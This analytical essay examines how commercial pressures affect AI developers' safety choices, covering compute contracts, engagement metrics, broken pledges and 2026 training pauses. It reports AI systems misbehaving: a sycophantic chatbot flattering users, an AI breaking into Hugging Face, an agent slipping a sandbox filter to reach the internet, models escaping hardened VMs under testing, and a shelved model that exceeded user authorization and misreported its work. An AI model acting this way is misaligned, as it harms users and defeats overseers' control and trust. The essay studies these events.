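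Outsiders know much less about OpenAI's obligations. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in signed computing contracts, including $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. That total includes the full stated amount of each contract, even when that amount is a maximum. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much the company would still owe if it slowed down.

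OpenAI's plans have also grown. In February 2026 it gave investors a computing target of about $600 billion by 2030. A July presentation put spending on computing and infrastructure at about $856 billion. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the two figures may not cover the same things. OpenAI can revise these projections far more easily than a signed contract.

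### Suppliers that own shares

Several of the companies that sell Anthropic computing power also own part of the company. After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%. The buyers in the $26 billion private sale were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Five of these seven already supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

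The investors' new shares carry no general vote, so their influence comes mostly from contracts. Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. These milestones reward adding capacity rather than launching early, but Anthropic needs revenue to pay for that capacity. Amazon benefits if Anthropic grows quickly, because Anthropic buys more from Amazon's cloud business and Amazon's shares in Anthropic become more valuable.

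Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic under a five-year commitment of $125.2 billion and has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion towards the rent, though Anthropic would not receive the loan in cash. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that interest is normally 9% a year but 13% on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach. Some defaults could also make much of the lease due immediately and limit Anthropic's use of the loan to pay it, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

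These terms would hurt Anthropic most if a long slowdown cut its revenue. Google could then defer its financing just as the bills became harder to pay, and a missed payment to Broadcom could make borrowing more expensive or impossible. A board considering a long pause would have to weigh this risk even if no supplier mentioned it.

Suppliers don't all want the same thing, however. If Anthropic held back a model, Google would lose money as a shareholder but might win customers for its own models. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that Broadcom's two roles create "potential conflicts of interest". As Zinner notes, the fact that suppliers have these contractual rights does not show that any of them has used the rights to pressure Anthropic.

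### Staff shares

Employees of a private company usually can't sell their stock until the company arranges a share sale or goes public. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. Because there are only a few such dates, the valuation on each can matter more to employees than the share price on an ordinary day matters to employees of a listed company.

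The worked example based on Stein's model suggests that concentrating share sales on one date could make short-termism worse. A manager who gave the current share price a weight of 0.2 cost the company $50 million a year by postponing safety work, or $100 million over two years. If the manager could sell nothing in the first year and so gave the price a weight of 0.4 in the second, the company would lose nothing in the first year but about $356 million in the second. This assumes that buyers of private shares react to profits as stock market investors do. However, large private investors can inspect a company's books and question its managers, though they may still not learn that it skipped a test.

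Equity can also discourage employees from criticizing their company. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened departing employees with the loss of stock they had already earned unless they signed an exit agreement promising never to criticize the company. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and believed this would cost about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the threat after it became public and released former employees from the promise. The pressure came from the contract as well as the stock's value, and a company can remove such a clause without changing what its employees own.

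It is harder to show that equity changes decisions about launches. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all staff threatened to leave while a share sale valuing the company at $86 billion was in doubt. The sale may have influenced them, but many also had other reasons to want Altman back. In contrast, many of the employees who signed July's statement on pacing development presumably did so despite owning stock that a slower pace could make less valuable.

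### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has made insulation from these pressures its main selling point. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It said its business model left safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". It planned to sell nothing until its first product, a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), was ready.

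Investors accepted this, giving SSI $1 billion in September 2024 at a reported valuation of $5 billion and another $2 billion the following April at $32 billion, when it still had no product. This fits Stein's prediction for young companies. SSI also turned down a large payout when Meta tried to buy it in 2025, according to CNBC.

Rivals could still hire SSI's people. Gross, its chief executive, left for Meta in the summer of 2025, and Sutskever took over. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that SSI might abandon its plan to release nothing before superintelligence. He said that superintelligence might take too long to build and that there was value in letting the world see powerful AI. The second reason concerns safety as much as money, since people may prepare better for something they have seen.

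SSI's first year and a half is consistent with its claim but a weak test of it. SSI had nothing to sell, so it lost no revenue by delaying, and it had not yet had to choose between releasing a finished model and holding it back. It also worked on a much smaller scale than Anthropic. The $3 billion SSI had raised by then would cover about two weeks of Anthropic's bills for the coming year. A developer that wants to spend as much as Anthropic needs either revenue from customers or backers with far more money and patience than SSI's.

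### Whether OpenAI is better off private

OpenAI announced its confidential filing in June partly because it expected the news to leak, according to *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* (Bonifacic, 2026). OpenAI said it might wait to go public because some things are easier to do as a private company. Those things could include a long safety delay, but they could equally include running heavy losses that public investors might dislike.

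OpenAI is private and publishes no accounts, but markets still compare its results with expectations. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, when a figure of about $70 billion had been circulating. Most of the confusion came from different ways of counting sales through cloud partners. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) records that CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day and Oracle's fell 6%. Both companies sell computing power to OpenAI, though the timing doesn't prove that the report caused the falls.

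A listing can also make a developer less dependent on a few backers. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted this for Anthropic in June and proved partly right. At the listing, Google and AMD paid Anthropic $12.5 billion that they had promised for later, so it no longer has to meet a revenue target or wait for chip deliveries to get the money. People who buy shares on the stock market also cannot ask the company for their money back and can only sell to someone else, whereas OpenAI's investors in 2024 could have become its creditors.

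This advantage shrinks if Anthropic needs to raise more money. Mowshowitz expects it to need more computing power, and if Anthropic sold stock to pay for that, it would depend on its share price, as Alphabet does. SAN also warned that analysts might consider Anthropic too slow if OpenAI released a stronger model first. Even after going public, Anthropic depends on its suppliers, which still own large stakes in it and control much of the computing power it needs.

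The case for disclosure is stronger. Anthropic had to publish 33 exhibits with its prospectus, including contracts with Google, Amazon and Broadcom, while OpenAI has published nothing comparable. A later *Adding it Up* piece by Cape Fear Advisors identified 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and data center hosts. Eight of them appeared in Anthropic's prospectus but not in the filings for 2026 of the company on the other side of the deal. Without the listing, outsiders might not have learned that Google's money came with a revenue condition. But Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets, so outsiders still cannot work out how long a delay would have to last before Google could hold back a payment.

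## When user growth conflicts with user wellbeing

Well before a quarter ends, a chatbot's developer can count how many people used the product each day, how many came back, and how many answers they marked with a thumbs-up. But delusions, loneliness and dependence develop over weeks or months, mostly in private, and companies seldom measure them. Meta rebuffed employees who wanted to study how social media affected teenagers' health, according to unredacted court documents described in Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*.

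Even a company looking for such harm would struggle to find it in a short test. Suppose a developer gives a new version of its chatbot to a million people for a week, while another million keep the old one. If 60.3% of the first group and 60% of the second come back the next day, the gap is more than four times what chance would normally produce, so the developer can be confident within days that the new version increases use.

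Now suppose the new version also causes signs of psychosis or mania in one extra person per 100,000. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of these conditions. At that rate, each group would already include about 700 such people. The new version would add ten, but chance alone would typically make the groups differ by about 37. The developer would need about 56 million people in each group for the extra cases to be twice the typical chance difference. If it launched the new version to 800 million users, about 8,000 more of them would show such signs.

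### How usage figures shape a chatbot

Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told the Times that OpenAI's decision to hire a firm to track usage in early 2023 was controversial because colleagues judged their work by how impressive a demonstration was. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company. OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and regards return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

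Users' reactions help OpenAI decide which version of a model to launch, as *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains. Staff run a candidate model through automated tests and safety checks, and experienced testers chat with it to see whether anything seems wrong. If the model looks promising, OpenAI gives it to a small share of users in an A/B test and compares their ratings and usage with those of people who still have the old version.

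Developers can also use those reactions in training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the developer scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

A small change in how much each signal counts can change which answer training favors. Suppose a user asks about a bad business idea. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and has a 90% chance. Training favors the honest answer if the thumbs-up counts for less than a third of the total score, and the flattering one if it counts for more.

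### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal and made other changes involving memory and more recent data. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

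Engineers made many versions and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees told the Times that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers from one of these, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. It was too eager to prolong the conversation and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's launch process included no test for such flattery, known as sycophancy, although the company's published principles discouraged it. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that malicious users might do. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

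Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the managers who approved the launch had a more specific warning than OpenAI described.

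OpenAI began releasing HH, a new version of ChatGPT's model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and it told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night. On Monday it began fully reverting to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

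OpenAI admitted that it had launched the GPT-4o update because the users who tried it seemed to like it, and said this was "the wrong call". In its first statement, reproduced in the OpenAI community forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when an A/B test looked good.

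OpenAI's admission makes this an unusually well-documented case of a company giving usage figures more weight than its staff's judgment. Neither account suggests that an investor demanded the launch or that anyone knowingly traded users' wellbeing for growth. The managers could easily have believed that users were better off with a version they preferred.

The quick reversal offers limited reassurance because this fault was so easy to see, and anyone could post a screenshot of absurd praise. OpenAI restored a version from March that was also among those Altman had called too sycophantic, but the company wanted to keep that version's gains in math, science and coding.

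### Growth targets after the rollback

The Times found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Reporters looked for these cases, so the count is weak evidence of how common such crises are. Some of these people might also have become ill without a chatbot.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that emerged over long conversations. Some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

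In October Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The same month, Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could make ChatGPT friendlier again.

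This is closer to a direct conflict between growth and wellbeing than the April launch was. Managers had a safer product, believed it was less popular, and set a growth target due in less than three months. But the reporting doesn't establish that OpenAI weakened any particular safeguard to reach the target, and a friendlier tone doesn't necessarily encourage delusions.

OpenAI had once made the opposite choice. In 2020 its staff worried about Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to offer AI companions and charged for erotic messages. The companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. OpenAI lost a customer, but it was then a research company with no mass-market product and much less revenue to protect.

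### Meta's chatbot rules and engagement goals

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. Meta confirmed the document's authenticity but called those passages erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

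*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) cites current and former employees who said the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement. Two of them said that in 2024 Zuckerberg had scolded managers for introducing digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this.

The rules also did not stop a chatbot from claiming to be a real person. In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old who had become confused in the years after a stroke, set out for New York to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was real and given him an address. He fell on the way and died three days later.

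Zuckerberg approved minors' access to chatbot companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions, according to documents filed by New Mexico's attorney general and covered in Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* notes that, according to the same filing, he opposed explicit conversations with minors but was also unwilling to add parental controls. Meta's spokesman denied the claims, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*. The state's lawyers chose which messages to quote, so the filing is probably one-sided.

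Most of the evidence on Meta's engagement goals concerns Instagram. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, a lawyer for a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media showed jurors a 2022 document with "milestones" for the app. It projected that average daily use would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the service valuable, the Daily Journal reported. He also testified that Instagram once had goals for time spent but now focused on "utility and value", according to KQ2. The jury found Meta and Google liable.

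George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's mental wellbeing team in 2022 and early 2023, testified in August 2026 about "Take a Break", a feature that suggests a ten-minute pause after a long session. Users had to turn it on themselves, and only about two in every 1,000 teenagers who used Instagram each week took up features of this kind. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* that someone proposed turning it on for everyone by default, but Instagram refused because it expected the change to lower its core metrics.

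Volichenko said that if those figures fell, several levels of management would have to explain the decline to their superiors. A manager could therefore have good reason to reject the default without thinking about the share price. Keeping the feature optional also let Instagram offer a safeguard that hardly reduced use.

That changed only under legal pressure. Meta's August settlement with the state attorneys general includes a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, which only a parent can raise. The settlement is worth up to $17.1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). EPIC, a privacy organization, notes that Meta will pay roughly 30% of the money only if TikTok and YouTube adopt matching restrictions and make their own payments. This condition gives the states a reason to pursue Meta's rivals too, which should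 reduce the risk that teenagers move to another app.

### What studies of chatbot users have found

OpenAI's first study of its users' emotional wellbeing, conducted with MIT, included a month-long experiment on 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. The humanlike voice made no difference, although the researchers had expected it to. The people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

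That result doesn't prove that heavy use was harmful, because the researchers did not control how much each person used ChatGPT, and lonely people may simply talk to it more. The result is still awkward for a company that counts frequent use as success, because its most active users may include many of those who are doing worst.

In *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships*, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) did vary the chatbot's behavior. In trials with 3,532 participants, they randomly assigned people to models that sought a personal relationship to different degrees. Over four weeks, the relationship-seeking models became less enjoyable, but people grew more attached to them and more interested in having AI companions in future. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health. A developer that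 looked only at return visits could therefore mistake growing attachment for satisfaction.

Flattery can mislead developers in a similar way. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested its effects on more than 1,600 people. People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again, so an ordinary A/B test would have favored the harmful version.

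OpenAI found that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Many of them would have had problems anyway. But mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since between 5% and 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking.

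### What developers changed

ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions, and parents can receive an alert if their child seems to be planning self-harm. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages so that it could give teenagers a more restricted version. The previous October, it said it would test future models before release for emotional reliance and for how they handle mental health emergencies. These tests matter most for launches, because staff who object to a model can now cite scores as well as their own impressions.

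Some of these measures, such as suggestions to take a break, hardly threaten daily use because people can dismiss them. Excluding users reduces usage more. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats in November 2025, and Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. Both companies gave up easily measured usage, though they were also facing lawsuits over harm to children.

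OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite protests from people who were attached to it. By then, according to the company, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, so removing it risked losing far fewer users than it would have the previous spring.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Altman said in 2024 that advertising would be a last resort for OpenAI. In February 2026 the company began testing ads in the United States for adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It promised to keep ads separate from ChatGPT's answers, not to sell conversations to advertisers, and not to show ads near sensitive subjects such as mental health. It also said it did not optimize ChatGPT for the time people spend on it.

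Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI as the test began, expected the first ads to follow these principles but doubted that later ones would. Hitzig argued in the New York Times that advertising would give the company strong incentives to override its own rules. Anthropic made a similar argument when it promised that month to keep Claude free of ads. Altman replied that ads would let OpenAI serve people who can't afford a subscription.

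The critics are right that advertising gives OpenAI an incentive to encourage heavier use. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in the same revenue from 30 conversations as from 300, and the company has to pay for the computing power used in the extra 270. A user who sees ads in most conversations can bring in up to ten times as much revenue by having 300 conversations instead of 30. OpenAI's ban on ads near sensitive subjects only partly removes this incentive, because someone who comes to depend on ChatGPT for emotional support may also use it to choose a hotel, and OpenAI can show ads in that conversation.

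But OpenAI was already trying to increase daily use before it sold any ads. At the time of the April launch and the October growth target, free users brought in no advertising revenue, but a growing audience helped to justify the company's valuation. Advertising therefore strengthens an existing incentive. Subscriptions also carry some risk, since people who feel attached to a chatbot are less likely to cancel.

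### Whether harmed users leave

Zuckerberg's claim that time spent is a proxy for value implies a more general defense of engagement goals: people stop using products that make them unhappy, so a company that wants long-term revenue has to look after its users.

Google's experience with search ads offers some support for this. In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang of Google found that people who saw too many poor ads learned to ignore ads altogether. Google then halved the number of ads it showed on mobile searches. Although it was a listed company, it gave up immediate revenue because a longer experiment had shown that its short-term figures were misleading. The complaints about HH had a similar effect on OpenAI, but within days.

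The defense is weaker for products people find hard to put down. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott and colleagues estimated from an experiment that self-control problems account for 31% of the time people spend on social media. When OpenAI took GPT-4o away, its most devoted users protested, and they may have included some of the people it had harmed.

Rare harm is hard to see in growth figures, even if every harmed user leaves. If all the users with possible signs of psychosis or mania stopped using ChatGPT, OpenAI would lose 0.07% of its users, about a seventieth of the increase it was targeting in October 2025. An update that drove all of them away but raised daily use by 1% would still look like a success.

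## What happened to safety promises under deadline pressure

Few safety commitments include a number that outsiders could later hold the company to, but OpenAI's July 2023 pledge did. The company promised 20% of its computing power over four years to research on controlling AI smarter than people. It gave the work to a new team, Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. In May 2024, both leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team.

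### The 20% pledge

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never came close to getting 20%, according to six people familiar with its work. The team's share came from a computing budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between the quarterly meetings, but managers routinely turned this team down. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

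It is still hard to say when OpenAI broke the promise because, according to one of Kahn's sources, the company never explained how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. A share of 1–2% falls far short of the first two, but under the third, OpenAI could have claimed to be on schedule until the summer of 2026. Disbanding the team made that claim hard to believe, though in principle other researchers could have used the computing power for the same purpose.

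Leike blamed commercial priorities, writing four days after OpenAI presented its GPT-4o model that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Chips that run safety experiments can also train or run products, so the refusals are consistent with his explanation. But nobody has published what OpenAI did with the chips instead, and office politics may have mattered too. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and Altman returned. Another said the team had lacked computing power from the start.

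OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Brockman replied publicly to Leike that the company had to "keep elevating our safety work", and described an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theories about future ones. OpenAI also said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research division so that they would not work in isolation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this argument seriously but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Fortune (2024) reported that eight more researchers, including co-founder John Schulman, left over the following months.

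### Shorter tests before launch

OpenAI's 2023 promise to the White House to test new models before release did not say how long the testers would have.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI presented the model on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to get ahead of Google. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team that ran the tests told the Post that the testing had been complete but rushed, and that the company was rethinking how it did such tests.

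In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's o3 model had less than a week to evaluate it. A person who tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said testers had six months for that model and that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to automated tests that made the work faster.

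That defense is reasonable up to a point, because a computer can run in an afternoon what once took a team a month, so calendar time is a poor measure of effort. But automated tests look for dangers somebody has already thought of, and the GPT-4 tester was describing dangers nobody had expected. The reports also rely mostly on unnamed people, some of whom may have wanted more time than any company would have given them. They are fairly good evidence that a rival's schedule led to shorter tests of GPT-4o, and weaker evidence that it did for o3. They contain no evidence that a financial report led to shorter tests of either model.

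### Safety reports that came late

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model. Under the White House pledge, Google should have published a safety report at the same time. It published a short document 22 days later, on 16 April, and a fuller report after that.

Google defended itself by saying that the March release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that the company had already tested the model for safety and would publish its report when the model became generally available. Anyone could already use the model in the Gemini app, so the experimental label made little difference to the public. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. Google told Time that it was keeping them.

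A late report may mean that the tests were unfinished at launch, or only that nobody had written them up. If Doshi was right, Google did the tests but withheld information about them. TechCrunch had noticed that Google was releasing models faster than reports on them, which suggests haste, but publishing a finished report costs almost nothing and need not delay a launch. Lost revenue therefore doesn't explain the delay well unless the tests were also behind schedule.

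OpenAI had similar lapses. It launched its "deep research" tool on 2 February 2025 and published the safety report 23 days later. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. The same week, in a post on its revised safety framework, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release" and listed deep research as one example of having done so. xAI was late with its safety framework. It published a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but did not publish it until August.

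A company that decides for itself what counts as "experimental" or "frontier" can miss a deadline without admitting that it had one.

### Two attempts to keep score

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked the 2023 promises more systematically. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find flaws, and scored each of the 16 companies that had signed. A company got a point for an item only if its own public documents showed that it had met the requirement by the end of 2024.

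The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024 and so had about five months to meet its commitments. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a trained model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have had good protections that they preferred not to describe.

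OpenAI's 83% score covers evidence through the end of the year in which it disbanded its Superalignment team and tested GPT-4o in a week. The score is consistent with the study's method. Wang and colleagues deliberately ignored press reports and leaks, and a company that tests a model for a week and publishes the results has still tested it. The study is a useful measure of whether companies can show they did the kind of thing they promised, but a company under pressure can do less of it without losing points.

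In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues rated the published safety frameworks of 12 developers, not the developers' conduct. They used 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

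These scores are very low partly because the standard is demanding. Aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from. A fairer comparison may be with what rivals already promise. A developer that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so a typical developer could improve a lot without promising anything that no competitor has promised.

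Most of the frameworks also say that the company "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". A company can hardly break a promise to consider something, so this wording makes it harder to tell when a developer has given way to a deadline. Every developer scored below 25% on saying how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened from one version to the next without a clear justification, and that seven of the 12 developers scored zero on involving internal auditors.

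In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's new law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking abilities as high, but it replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods. It said it had no evidence that this model could, and that it would clarify the framework's ambiguous wording.

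### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI's conduct six months later was much more cautious. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* promised that any model that reached Critical, the most dangerous level, would need safeguards during development, whether or not the company meant to sell it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached that level in hacking. It slowed Astra's development and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI did not conclude that Astra was Critical until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, so it acted more than three weeks before its own finding would have obliged it to.

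OpenAI had also just had a bad accident in which its AI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The company reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tried smaller ones. Safety work was the first to move to the more secure systems.

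OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" but gave no total. It said monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activities. This figure is unrelated to the 20% from 2023, which was a share of all the computing power OpenAI had secured. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

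The second pause followed a smaller failure. On 20 September, an AI agent was training on search tasks with a stored copy of the web when it found a gap in the filter meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped that run, then halted all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had closed the gap and attacked the system again to look for others. OpenAI resumed on 1 October with no live internet access for frontier training.

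The repairs were worth making but incomplete. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new defenses, and *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the models escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet. On 22 October, three weeks after the restart, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several more vulnerabilities, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

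Both pauses were real sacrifices, but neither is a strong test of short-term financial pressure. Customers could keep using and paying for the models OpenAI had already released, so halting training barely affected that month's sales, though it threatened later ones. And a company whose AI has just hacked another business has selfish reasons to pause and investigate, even without a safety framework.

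### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The finished model had been due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and could do more complex work with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, Kanchwala reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The tests measured whether the model did only what users had authorized and whether it truthfully reported what it had done.

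OpenAI published no estimate of the cost, but a rough one is possible. Its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion in early October, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Suppose that GPT-6.1 would have raised revenue by 5% and that customers waited six weeks longer for a better model:

$50 billion × 5% × 6/52 ≈ $290 million

That is about 2.3% of a quarter's revenue, easily enough to make a listed company miss its consensus forecast. If the model would have raised revenue by 10%, the cost doubles. The estimate leaves out customers who switched permanently to a rival, and it may be too high if OpenAI could reuse most of the work in the successor. By the same reasoning, if the two-week pause in August delayed a similar launch by two weeks, it cost about $100 million.

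OpenAI was private, so it had no quarterly forecast to miss. But it was trying to raise money that autumn and would presumably have preferred to show investors a new model. The decision is the best evidence so far that a developer will give up a launch because of a poor test result.

It is less clear that the developer went against its customers' wishes by shelving the model. A business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts wants the agent to stay within its instructions and report truthfully on its work. Shelving a model that did neither protects the product's reputation as well as the public. A model that customers loved but that was dangerous only to other people would be a harder case.

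### Anthropic's restricted Mythos models

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to that harder case, because paying customers would gladly have used the model and most of the danger was to people who had never dealt with Anthropic. In April 2026 the company announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would not be offered to the general public. Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology companies and about 40 other organizations so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

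No written promise required this decision, and Anthropic said explicitly that it did not follow from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had loosened that policy two months earlier by dropping its commitment to pause. A developer can evidently abandon a promise and still show restraint soon afterwards, so judging companies by their documents alone can be misleading.

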